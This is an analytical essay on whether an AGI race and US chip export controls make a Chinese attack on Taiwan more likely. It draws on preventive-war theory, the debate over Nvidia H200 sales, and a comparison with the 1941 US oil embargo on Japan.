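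Beijing would have to know roughly when AGI will arrive. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were among those who expected it by 2029, according to Defense One. But a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper adds that estimates have since come down quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. An arrival date of 2029 could make an attack soon look useful, while a date in the 2040s would give Beijing plenty of time. If Beijing attacked because it expected AGI by 2029 and the later date proved right, it would have fought a terrible war for a delay it didn't need.

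### A confident forecast that failed

Early in 2026 a commenter on an internet forum argued that invading Taiwan as soon as that summer made good sense for China, assuming Beijing was rational and fully informed. The commenter gave several reasons for haste. The United States would eventually have a robot army that could defend the strait cheaply. American AI depended on many Taiwanese companies besides TSMC, including makers of servers and other parts. AI might soon start improving itself, and each year China waited would give American labs another $500 billion of equipment. The Communist Party might not survive in a world with powerful AI, and a later American president might be more willing than Trump to fight.

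Other people on the forum disagreed. One pointed out that Washington had just begun to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China, so an invasion would probably destroy China's main source of compute and a large share of its trade. The same person thought a Beijing that really believed in self-improving AI would put more money into its AI industry and use diplomacy to get more chips. Another doubted that most leaders outside the West expected useful military AI to need huge amounts of compute, arrive before China caught up in chips, and be hard to copy cheaply. An early invasion makes sense only if all three are true.

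The summer passed without an invasion, which counts against this version of the closing-window idea, though one summer doesn't refute the idea in general. The commenter's reasons all applied in the spring of 2026, and if Beijing had seen its situation that way, it should at least have been preparing to act. Either Beijing judged some of the facts differently or it thought the likely losses too great.

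### Reasons to doubt that Beijing would fight a preventive war

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which fear of AGI might lead to a preventive war and concluded that the probability was low in absolute terms. Their framework, as quoted in Import AI, has four variables: the shift in power leaders expect, how well the available attacks would work, what those attacks would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They found that preventive war is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and lasting benefits for whoever gets there first.

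Three of these variables mostly weigh against an attack on Taiwan. The size of the shift in power is uncertain, an attack would delay AGI by a useful amount only in some cases, and the losses would be enormous. The fourth, whether leaders expect a war anyway, makes Taiwan more dangerous than other possible targets, such as American data centers. Since Beijing has never ruled out force, some of its leaders may well believe that a war over Taiwan will come one day whatever happens in AI, in which case the AI race would mostly affect its timing.

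Burdette and Demelash also thought a country would be more likely to attack to protect a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from reaching AGI first. A country that already has AGI knows the technology is possible, and it may have new weapons to attack with. Given current leads, that country would probably be the United States, and its target would be Chinese AI projects. This would still be a US–China war, and it could spread to the Taiwan Strait, but it differs from the war people usually worry about, in which Beijing attacks because it thinks its window is closing.

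Intelligence is another problem for anyone planning such a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from a RAND researcher, argues that information about a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting one, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. It also argues that neither country can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Taiwan's advanced fabs are easier targets because they are few and within range of Chinese missiles. But the intelligence problem still applies fully to Taiwan, because Beijing would have to attack years before AGI arrived. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish listing of a paper's abstract, allows that uncertainty might make preventive pressure especially powerful, or might discourage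 leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how near the danger is.

Fearon himself now doubts that AI will shift power that far. He contributed an essay to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argues there that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces from AI-assisted attack and that even superintelligence would have difficulty overcoming them. If he is right, China would keep its nuclear deterrent even after losing the race to AGI, so losing would not threaten its survival. But nuclear weapons are better at protecting China from attack than at helping it conquer Taiwan, so Beijing's chance of taking the island could still fall.

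The *Triple Risk* paper, which argues against racing to superintelligence, finds it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Training a model looks much more harmless than shipping missiles to Cuba. People abroad would probably agree, which would make it harder for Beijing to present an attack as self-defense. But Beijing could instead justify an attack on Taiwan with its claim to the island, which it has made since 1949.

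Yet the same paper concludes that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. Part of the reason is that governments can count planes and missiles but have no good way to measure AI capabilities, so the two sides may reach very different estimates of who is stronger. One of them may also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers have already compromised its systems. Both may then go to war believing they will probably win. This misjudgment of strength is Fearon's other cause of war, and it doesn't require either side to fear decline. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, argues that both causes contribute to a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence, and that commitment problems contribute more.

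A war over Taiwan in the next few years looks more likely to result from misjudgment than from a deliberate preventive attack by China. Chinese leaders would start a preventive war only if they expected a sudden and lasting American advantage, had a good idea of when it would come, and thought they would probably win a war now. Misjudgment requires only a crisis over something other than AI, such as an arms sale or a declaration by Taiwan's president, and two governments that each overestimate what their AI can do.

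## Do US chip export controls raise Beijing's incentive to attack?

American export controls limit how many of Taiwan's best chips China can get. Critics think this makes an attack on the island more likely, because a China that can't buy those chips loses less if a war destroys the fabs that make them, and because Beijing resents being cut off. Defenders reply that the controls hold back China's armed forces and keep its industry reliant on foreign suppliers, which should make Beijing more cautious.

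### From Huawei to the remote-access rule

In 2020, the Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei makes phones and telephone networks, and it had been one of TSMC's largest customers. The administration used the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which forbids companies anywhere in the world to sell a blacklisted firm goods made with American tools, software or designs. TSMC's fabs use American tools, so TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei. Officials worried mainly about Huawei's role in telephone networks, not about AI, so Huawei would probably have lost TSMC even without an AI race.

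The Biden administration's rules of 7 October 2022 targeted AI by limiting both sales of the most powerful accelerators to China and China's ability to make its own. Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, considered the limits on chipmaking more significant in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, his chapter of the 2023 report *Silicon Triangle*. American suppliers now needed a license, which officials would normally refuse, to sell to Chinese factories making logic chips at 16 nanometers or below (smaller numbers mean more advanced processes). A year later the administration tightened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the limits.

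Trump changed course in December 2025, saying after he met Xi that Nvidia could sell its H200 accelerator to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Under the terms, shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and a 25 percent tariff applied as they passed through the country, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, Rubin, and Trump never approved sales of Blackwell, the generation in between, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

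Some Chinese AI companies had been renting American chips in foreign data centers instead of buying them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop such arrangements from getting around the existing export controls (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that will give a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold, which is equivalent to roughly 750 H200s. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

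Congress wanted to go further. Nvidia had lost much of its goodwill there after a scandal over its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where advanced chips end up. Under the Match Act, Washington would first negotiate limits on chipmaking machines with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose its own limits on their companies.

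### Thompson's case for selling chips to China

Ben Thompson was worrying about the controls and Taiwan before most people had heard of large language models. When Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, he warned that cutting China off diminished "the deterrent value of TSMC's operations". He set out the whole argument in February 2025 on Stratechery, in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*:

1. As long as China needs TSMC's chips, the silicon shield gives it a strong reason to leave the island alone.
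2. American restrictions since 2018 have taught Chinese companies to do without TSMC. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, now makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators on a 7-nanometer process that depends on Western machines.
3. Ascend chips are less efficient than Nvidia's best, but they may be good enough to run AI models. That work depends heavily on how quickly memory can feed the processor, which Huawei can improve without a better process. China can also make up for inefficient chips by building more data centers and power plants, which it does faster than the United States.
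4. American AI still relies completely on TSMC, and the United States also needs Taiwan for older chips, the kind in cars and refrigerators, which no company has a commercial reason to make in new American fabs.
5. A war would therefore hurt China less than it once would have, and America more.

DeepSeek provides some evidence that restrictions teach Chinese companies to cope. Its engineers used the H800, a weakened chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time. According to an issue brief from ICLE, a law and economics think tank, they got around its slow connections by setting aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips.

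Thompson proposed making China depend on Taiwan again. He thought Washington should let Chinese companies, including Huawei, have their chips made at TSMC and buy Nvidia's best accelerators. He expected Huawei to keep ordering from SMIC, but less, and with less urgency. He also wanted Washington to close the loopholes in its limits on chipmaking machines, so that Chinese fabs would fall further behind and TSMC would remain worth protecting. In the meantime, he wanted subsidies for older types of fab in the United States and several measures to win customers for Intel. He saw China's dependence on Taiwan as a necessary compromise until the United States could make its own chips.

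He acknowledged that ending the chip ban would "unleash China in terms of AI" and that tighter limits on chipmaking machines might push China to develop its own. In a follow-up on Stratechery, he conceded that ending the ban "might be a mistake" and said he only hoped that advocates of more curbs realized they could be wrong too.

Even if Thompson is right that the controls raise Beijing's incentive to attack, the effect may be small. In the invented example used earlier for preventive war, Beijing attacks only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 0.25, the joint cost of war, of which China bears 0.10. Suppose that losing the best AI chips accounts for a fifth of China's share, or 0.02. If controls have already cut China off from those chips, war would no longer take them away, and the threshold falls to 0.23. A fifth is probably too high, since China's share also includes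 dead soldiers, sanctions, lost trade and the risk of nuclear war. Under the controls, Chinese manufacturers also still buy less advanced Taiwanese chips for ordinary products, and a war would stop those deliveries.

### Would China have stayed dependent without the controls?

Thompson's argument assumes that China would have kept relying on TSMC if Washington had let it. But the historian Chris Miller, author of *Chip War*, has pointed out that China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. Pottinger notes that in 2014 China's State Council published guidelines for building the world's dominant chip industry by 2030, with Chinese fabs meeting 70 percent of the country's demand by 2025. That was four years before Washington's first move against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and eight before the October 2022 rules. Pottinger also cites an estimate that Beijing had earmarked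 $160 billion in subsidies by 2017.

The controls didn't give Beijing the goal of chip self-sufficiency, but they may have made it much easier to reach by giving Chinese companies a reason to share it. Huawei kept ordering from TSMC for years after 2014 because TSMC's chips were better, until the American ban made it SMIC's most motivated customer. I think Thompson and his critics disagree because he focuses on what Chinese companies wanted, which changed a lot, while they focus on what the state wanted, which hardly changed.

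Pottinger wanted limits on chipmaking machines close to those in Thompson's plan, but earlier and broader. He would have extended them to machines for 28-nanometer chips, an older type, and to the parts that Chinese toolmakers buy abroad. NAURA, China's largest maker of chipmaking equipment, depended on American, European and Japanese firms for many of these parts. He compared chips to oil and said the aim was "to prevent China from becoming OPEC", because a China that dominated chipmaking could cut off everyone else. Keeping chips out of China was not his main aim, except for those that would go into missiles, supercomputers and surveillance systems.

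He connected this to Taiwan by calling an attack on the island "an act of optimism" and suggesting that Xi might be less optimistic if he knew war would cut off foreign chips and tools. But he thought chips were unlikely to be a main reason for or against an invasion, and he wrote that if Taiwan has a silicon shield, "Beijing does not yet fear it". If he is right, there is less reason for Thompson's worry as well, since the controls can't have done much damage to a shield that wasn't deterring Beijing.

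Pottinger conceded that export controls usually delay a rival but seldom stop it. Limits on chipmaking machines also give Chinese companies a reason to build their own, just as limits on chips did. But these limits have one advantage over Thompson's proposal to sell China American chips, because they work without Beijing's cooperation, while China can refuse to buy the chips.

### What happened when Washington offered the H200

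The H200 sales tested whether selling chips to China creates dependence. The ten approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pushed Commerce Department staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

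Few Nvidia H200 chips reached mainland China even after the US licensed their sale. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in mid-July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November a huge stock had built up in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

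| Stage | Chips |
|---|---|
| Washington approved for export, December 2025 to May 2026 | 879,868 |
| Beijing might let in, as reported in July | fewer than 200,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 |
| Reached each of several large Chinese internet companies | about 10,000 |

The approval figure covers both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. It comes from RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026), a weak source, though the site was reporting records released by the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Even if all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips each, the total would be 100,000, about 11 percent of the approvals. Some more chips arrived through intermediaries, but nobody has published how many.

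For the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of the chip family that includes the H200. If those sales covered 600,000 chips, each sold for $4,000, far less than an H200 costs. So either Nvidia hadn't yet counted most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or the stock was smaller than Reuters heard. On 17 November the company said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

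Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules. But Beijing held the H200s back. Officials would reportedly allow limited purchases for training models but wanted companies to run the finished models on Chinese processors where possible.

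This is a problem for Thompson's plan. Chinese companies would willingly depend on Nvidia, and through it on TSMC, but Beijing, which would decide whether to go to war, limits that dependence. Its motive could be ordinary industrial policy, distrust of Washington, or a wish to be able to withstand a cutoff in wartime. These motives have very different implications for Taiwan, and the H200 episode is consistent with all of them.

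It was also a fairly weak version of what Thompson proposed. Washington offered an older chip under licenses it could withdraw, whereas he wanted to sell China the best chips and let Huawei use TSMC again. Beijing might find his offer harder to turn down, especially since TSMC would be making Huawei's own designs. But Beijing would also have to believe the offer would last, and less than a year after the January rule, Congress was preparing to restrict sales again. That would have strengthened the case in China against relying on American chips.

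### Does being cut off make Beijing angrier?

Controls could raise the risk of war even if China lost nothing of value, because Beijing can treat them as evidence of American intentions. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". A Chinese leader could reasonably conclude that Washington means to hold China down and that a clash is coming sooner or later. Burdette and Demelash list that expectation among the factors that make preventive war more likely. The same fear underlies comparisons with the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941.

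When Congress moved to put the three chip bills into the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the curbs as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, but that same week Xi greeted Trump with a hug at the airport in Shenzhen and told him the two sides should manage disagreements "to prevent conflicts from escalating". An economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* thought Beijing needed above all to stop the spiral of new controls and saw Trump as its best hope of doing so.

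Beijing's obvious means of retaliation are economic. It can restrict rare earth exports again, or let its suspended ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States resume. These measures hurt American industry directly, and Beijing can reverse them, unlike an invasion. Xi seems to think in similar terms. In a 2020 speech that Pottinger quotes, he called for making foreign supply chains depend on China, as a "deterrent capability" against anyone who tried to cut China off.

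The Hong Kong stockpile also makes it hard to believe that Beijing's main grievance is a lack of H200s. Beijing probably resents the curbs on chipmaking machines more, because they obstruct a national goal that Xi has stated publicly for years. If so, Thompson's plan would aggravate Beijing's main grievance while removing a lesser one.

### Do the controls keep China's armed forces weaker?

Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, objected to the H200 sales because "we are arming China". If he is right, the controls lower Beijing's chance of winning a war and so make one less likely. Pottinger cites a 2021 report that American chip technology had helped China overtake the United States in hypersonic weapons. He also describes Phytium, a Chinese company that made supercomputers for the military. TSMC manufactured its processors until Washington blacklisted it.

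Most weapons need chips far less advanced than the H200. According to Pottinger, even the most advanced American weapons use chips of 28 nanometers or older, which the 2022 rules mostly did not restrict. A military program that needs a few thousand better chips can probably smuggle them, especially since BIS has at times had only two officers in China to check where American exports end up. The controls do more to limit how much AI China as a whole can build and run, which would affect the military balance in the strait only to the extent that AI matters in a war there.

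That effect would also come late. The PLA could attack this year with the missiles and ships it has, regardless of its supply of accelerators, while a shortage of compute would hold it back more in the 2030s. Controls that reduce China's future strength but not its present strength give it less reason to wait. On the earlier numbers, this still wouldn't be enough to cause a war, because the controls would have to halve China's chance of winning, and stopping that chance from rising would do much less than that.

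### Measuring the effect

Thompson and Pottinger both reason from incentives. Neither measures whether Chinese military pressure on Taiwan changed when Washington tightened or loosened the controls, so their evidence can't settle their disagreement.

The effect of chip controls on Beijing's behavior toward Taiwan is hard to separate from the effect of politics. Beijing's large drills around Taiwan in August 2022 came two months before the October export controls and followed a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. A simple comparison of the years before and after October 2022 would also pick up the PLA's growth and Taiwan's 2024 election. Washington's loosening of chip policy in December 2025 is a slightly cleaner case, because relations over Taiwan stayed tense. Beijing held live-fire drills over the $11 billion arms sale shortly afterwards. If access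 to American chips had a large effect on how hard Beijing presses Taiwan, those drills should have been milder than earlier ones, but the arms sale could easily have hidden a small effect.

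## Is the 1941 US oil embargo on Japan a good comparison?

In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off most of Japan's oil, and little more than four months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The episode worries people who follow the chip controls, because an economic measure meant to restrain a rival seems to have provoked it.

The comparison starts from the idea that chips now matter as oil once did. In June 2020 the entrepreneur Steve Blank wrote that controlling advanced chipmaking might prove "like controlling the oil supply" in the 20th century, a line that the think tank Defense Priorities later quoted. Global chip exports are already worth more than oil and gas exports. *Is Chips the New Oil?* (Ke 2026) cites a Deutsche Bank analysis that put chip exports at $1.61 trillion and oil and gas exports at $1.53 trillion over the four quarters to March 2026.

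A week after the October 2022 chip rules, *Biden's justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer*, in the Washington Examiner, argued that the rules were necessary but dangerous, because American export controls had led Japan to strike in 1941 before it lost the means to fight. *America's chip war with China*, in The Spectator, called the chip embargo "every bit as aggressive as the US ban on oil sales". The ChinaTalk podcast episode *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* compared the chip controls with the "ABCD circle" of America, Britain, China and the Dutch, which Japanese leaders believed was closing around them.

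Pottinger, by contrast, hopes that China's dependence on foreign chips can help deter a war. The question of whether dependence restrains a country or provokes it had already come up in 1941.

### From scrap metal to oil

Japan seized Manchuria from China in 1931 and began a full-scale war against China in 1937. By the summer of 1941, well over a million Japanese soldiers occupied large parts of the country and the fighting showed no sign of dying down, according to Maechling's *Pearl Harbor 1941*. The Japanese navy and much of the economy ran on American oil.

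President Franklin Roosevelt restricted exports to Japan in steps. In 1940 he limited aviation fuel and the best scrap metal, and that October he banned iron and steel exports (Hannaford, *Trump's Iran strategy could contain China*). He did not restrict ordinary oil, partly because he feared that doing so would lead Japan to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Japan tried to buy more oil from that colony, but the talks failed on 17 June 1941. On 2 July Japan's leaders met before Emperor Hirohito and agreed to push south, according to Takshashila Institution's *US-Dutch oil embargo and Pearl Harbor* (2025) and most histories of the war.

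Later that month Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, a French colony from which they could reach Malaya, Singapore and the Indies. Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on 25 July, as Legion Magazine recounts. Nakagawa dates the ban on oil exports to 1 August.

Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted a complete embargo. On paper, Japan could still apply for licenses to buy lower grades of oil and to use its frozen dollars to pay for them. In *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007), Edward Miller argues that Roosevelt meant the freeze as a flexible tool, and that officials under Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, turned it into an embargo by never releasing the money. Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy that began soon after the First World War. In either case, US oil shipments to Japan stopped, and Britain and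 the Dutch government in exile joined the embargo, which closed off the obvious alternative suppliers.

The embargo cut off 80 percent of the oil Japan needed, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record 2009), a study for the US Army War College. Japan had stockpiled oil for such an emergency, and its planners expected the fuel to last about 24 months, according to a Honolulu Star-Advertiser article on Record's work. Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor at the end of July that a war would shorten this to about 18 months. The United States would restore trade only if Japan left its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdrew its troops from Indochina and China.

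On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed to finish preparing for war by late October and to decide on war if diplomacy had made no progress by early October. The prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, asked to meet Roosevelt, who declined. Konoe's government fell in October, and General Tojo Hideki replaced him. On 5 November the leaders gave diplomacy until the end of the month, and on 20 November they made a last offer, to withdraw from southern Indochina in exchange for oil and trade. Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied on 26 November with a note, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* series, that called on Japan to withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina. The emperor approved war on 1 December.

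Record describes the attack on Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941, as a flanking raid. Japan's main operation was the conquest of Southeast Asia, where the oil was, and it wanted to keep the American fleet from interfering.

### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) turns this history into a general theory. Liberal scholars argue that trade prevents war because countries don't want to lose its benefits. Many realists, who see world politics mainly as a struggle for power and security, argue that trade causes conflict because it leaves countries vulnerable. Copeland says either can be right, depending on what leaders expect. A country that depends on trade has good reason to keep the peace if its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose it, the country may fight to secure the goods and markets it needs.

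He illustrates this with a country whose economy produces 100 units without trade. Trade raises output to 110, but because the country specializes, losing that trade later would cut output to 85. Its real dependence on trade is the full 25-unit difference between 110 and 85.

Suppose also, with a number that isn't Copeland's, that a war would leave the country with 95. If it thinks there is a chance *p* that trade will continue, peace is worth

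*110p + 85(1 − p) = 85 + 25p*

which is less than 95 when *p* is below 40 percent. A country that is 70 percent sure of its trade would keep the peace, and one that is only 20 percent sure would fight. But if war would leave it with 70, it would keep the peace even if it were certain to lose all its trade, since it would still have 85.

Copeland estimates that the oil restrictions were causing Japan to decline by about 20 percent a year. He thinks its leaders still preferred to regain the oil through negotiation, tried three rounds of diplomacy, and turned firmly to war only in late November, when they saw that Roosevelt would not relent.

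Two months before the 2022 chip rules, Copeland (2022) applied the theory to Taiwan in *When Trade Leads to War*. He wrote that China depended on Taiwanese chips to catch up with the United States, as Japan's position had depended on oil, and that Chinese leaders might take the island if they suspected Washington would cut them off. He advised the Biden administration to assure Beijing that it would keep receiving chips from Taiwan, though not necessarily the machines that make them. The October rules restricted both the chips and the machines.

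China has not attacked in the four years since, which counts against a strong reading of his warning. It is weaker evidence against the theory itself, because the rules blocked only the best AI chips and China kept most of its trade. Copeland has also become less worried about chips. In July 2025, on the Bloomberg podcast episode *How a Trade War With China Could Become a Hot War*, he still warned of a "1941 scenario" if the two economies decoupled. But he supported continued chip restrictions and thought an attack on Taiwan very unlikely, because China depends heavily on trade. He said its imports and exports equal 38 percent of its economy and cited an estimate that a full break with the West could shrink that economy by 15 to 17 percent.

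By August 1941 Japan had already lost its trade with the United States, so it could not lose that trade by going to war. China still has most of its trade, and an attack on Taiwan could cut it off.

### Did the embargo cause the war?

The 1941 comparison is useful only if the embargo made war more likely, and scholars dispute this. In a review roundtable on Copeland's book (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Patrick Shea pointed out that, on Copeland's own evidence, a war in the Pacific was coming whether or not Washington cut off trade. With oil, Japan would probably have attacked the Soviet Union. Copeland agreed that Japan was determined to attack somewhere, and argued that Roosevelt therefore kept the sanctions to draw Japan south and save the Soviet Union from fighting Germany and Japan at once. If Copeland is right, the embargo affected whom Japan fought more than whether it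 fought, and Washington knowingly accepted the risk. His reading of Roosevelt's motives is controversial, and it is hard to reconcile with Miller's account, in which officials created the embargo behind the president's back.

Shea also asked why Japan didn't attack before it lost the oil, if expecting to lose trade drives countries to war. Copeland answered that governments try diplomacy first because they are reluctant to start a spiral of hostility. His answer makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since the theory is then consistent with war before or after a cutoff.

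Other historians emphasize the war in China. Pash's *The China Card* finds the origins of the Pacific war in relations between China and the United States from 1933 onwards. Michael Barnhart's *Japan Prepares for Total War* (1987) traces the conflict to Japanese officers who concluded from the First World War that their country needed its own supply of raw materials. They tried to get it by conquest, and the fighting made Japan more dependent on American goods. Without the war in China, Washington would have had little reason to impose an embargo, and Japan would have burned much less oil.

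Benjamin Fordham, another of the reviewers, observed that assassinations and other pressures had left Japan with uncompromising leaders, so committed to its status as a great power that they started a war many of them expected to lose. Other leaders might have chosen differently. Record gives pride nearly as much weight as economics, arguing that no Japanese government could have accepted the American terms without humiliation.

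In a passage that HistoryNet quotes, the political scientist Scott Sagan rejects the idea that Japan was simply irrational. On that view, Japan's leaders chose war against a stronger country because economic ruin and submission to American demands looked worse. Sagan and Fordham may both be right, because leaders can calculate carefully in pursuit of goals that other leaders wouldn't share.

### How the two cases differ

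Unlike oil, which is used up when burned, an accelerator keeps working for years. The table assumes a complete cutoff, no home production and no worn-out chips. As in the earlier examples, China starts with a fifth of America's compute, and American compute doubles every year.

| Time since the cutoff | Japan's oil | China's compute | China's compute as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 24 months' supply | Full amount | 20% |
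| After 12 months | 12 months' supply | Full amount | 10% |
| After 24 months | None | Full amount | 5% |

The oil embargo would have left Japan's fleet stuck in port after two years. Two years into a chip cutoff, China would have as much compute as before, and its ships and missiles would still work. It would lose ground to the United States, but that matters greatly only if compute turns into economic or military power as quickly as believers in AGI expect. Copeland would take this loss seriously. When Shea objected that a country can eventually rebuild what it lost in a cutoff, Copeland replied that its rivals will have grown in the meantime. But China's leaders would have to rely on a forecast about AI to judge the loss, whereas Japan's could calculate how many months their oil would last.

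**How complete the cutoff is.** The American, British and Dutch measures together stopped nearly all of Japan's imported oil. The chip controls stop far less, and Beijing has rejected some of the chips they allow. Until the November 2026 rule, Chinese companies could also rent better chips abroad. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, defends this as a deliberate policy that drew Chinese business away from China's own fabs. The cutoff is becoming more complete but is still far from an embargo.

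Japan could use the oil it captured in the Dutch East Indies, but Taiwan's fabs would be far less useful to China because they need foreign supplies. Dutch and British engineers wrecked many of the region's wells and refineries before they left, yet Japanese crews had much of the oil flowing again within about a year. American submarines then sank tankers carrying it to Japan. The usefulness of what is captured is the most important difference between the two cases, because Japan went south to take the oil. The 1941 case is therefore evidence about seizure, the weaker of the two motives for attacking Taiwan's chip industry. It is little guide to the other motive, denying the chips to rivals, because destroying the wells would not have solved Japan's oil shortage.

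Japan had very little oil of its own. Copeland pointed out on the podcast that it tried and failed to make synthetic fuel, while Germany made a good deal of its fuel from coal. He said in 2025 that China still imported 70 to 75 percent of its semiconductors, or at least of its advanced ones. But a country that can make an inferior substitute has an alternative to war that Japan lacked.

Each month that Japan delayed in 1941 used up fuel it would need for the war, while American shipyards were building a much larger fleet. ChinaTalk's episode calls this sense of running out of time "temporal claustrophobia." China's military position in the Taiwan Strait has been improving, so its generals have less reason to hurry than Japan's did. However, US technology controls may work faster than this suggests. The Hindustan Times column cites a Reuters report that tighter limits on chips and distillation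 were noticeably slowing Chinese AI within weeks.

In 1941, Washington's terms for lifting the oil embargo required Japan to give up much of its empire. Washington has attached no such demand to the chip controls. Beijing doesn't have to choose between chips and its claim to Taiwan, so it can live with the controls without publicly backing down. But it also has no concession to offer that would reliably end them. In Copeland's terms, this could make Beijing's trade expectations permanently pessimistic, at least for the best chips.

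China can also retaliate in a way that Japan could not, because Japan sold nothing that Americans needed as badly as they need Chinese rare earths. When Donald Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent in April 2025, Beijing restricted rare earth exports, and by 12 May the two governments had agreed to a truce. Copeland credits the rare earths for the speed of the deal.

### What the comparison does support

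These differences make the 1941 case a poor guide to how likely the chip controls are to cause a war. It is more useful for understanding how governments misjudge each other during an embargo. Acheson said before Pearl Harbor that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from an attack on the United States. Japan attacked anyway, and the disaster followed. Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the raid, had himself warned in 1940 that Tokyo would burn to the ground three times. American officials who are sure that Beijing would never start a ruinous war over Taiwan are relying on an argument that failed in 1941, although the threat of nuclear war makes it stronger now.

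If Miller is right, 1941 also shows how a limited measure can become a total one without a clear decision by the president. Today's controls rely on licenses too, so officials can tighten them sharply by approving fewer. Beijing might see this as deliberate hostility, whatever the White House intended.

Choosing 1941 as the comparison introduces a bias, because people remember that embargo for the war that followed. Fordham similarly criticized Copeland's method for examining crises, wars and the periods leading up to them but leaving out great powers that stayed at peace. By contrast, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic technology to the Soviet bloc for more than forty years through a committee called CoCom, and the superpowers never went to war with each other. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies and that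 the controls on China are similarly porous. Leaks may have helped keep the peace by leaving Moscow less desperate, and nuclear weapons surely helped too. In both respects, China's situation looks more like the Soviet Union's than Japan's.

### What would bring the cases closer

Washington could make its chip restrictions much more like the 1941 oil embargo. If it stopped China from buying any Taiwanese chips, including ordinary ones, Chinese factories would begin to run short within months. Cutting off the chemicals and spare parts that Chinese fabs need would have a similar effect, because fabs use these up much as engines use fuel. If Washington then offered to restore supplies only in return for a political concession over Taiwan, Beijing would face a choice like Japan's.

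The threat of wider sanctions might matter more than any chip rule. Copeland reported that in June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist called for an invasion to secure Taiwan's chip plants if the United States imposed sanctions like those on Russia. That was one economist's opinion, and those sanctions went far beyond chips.

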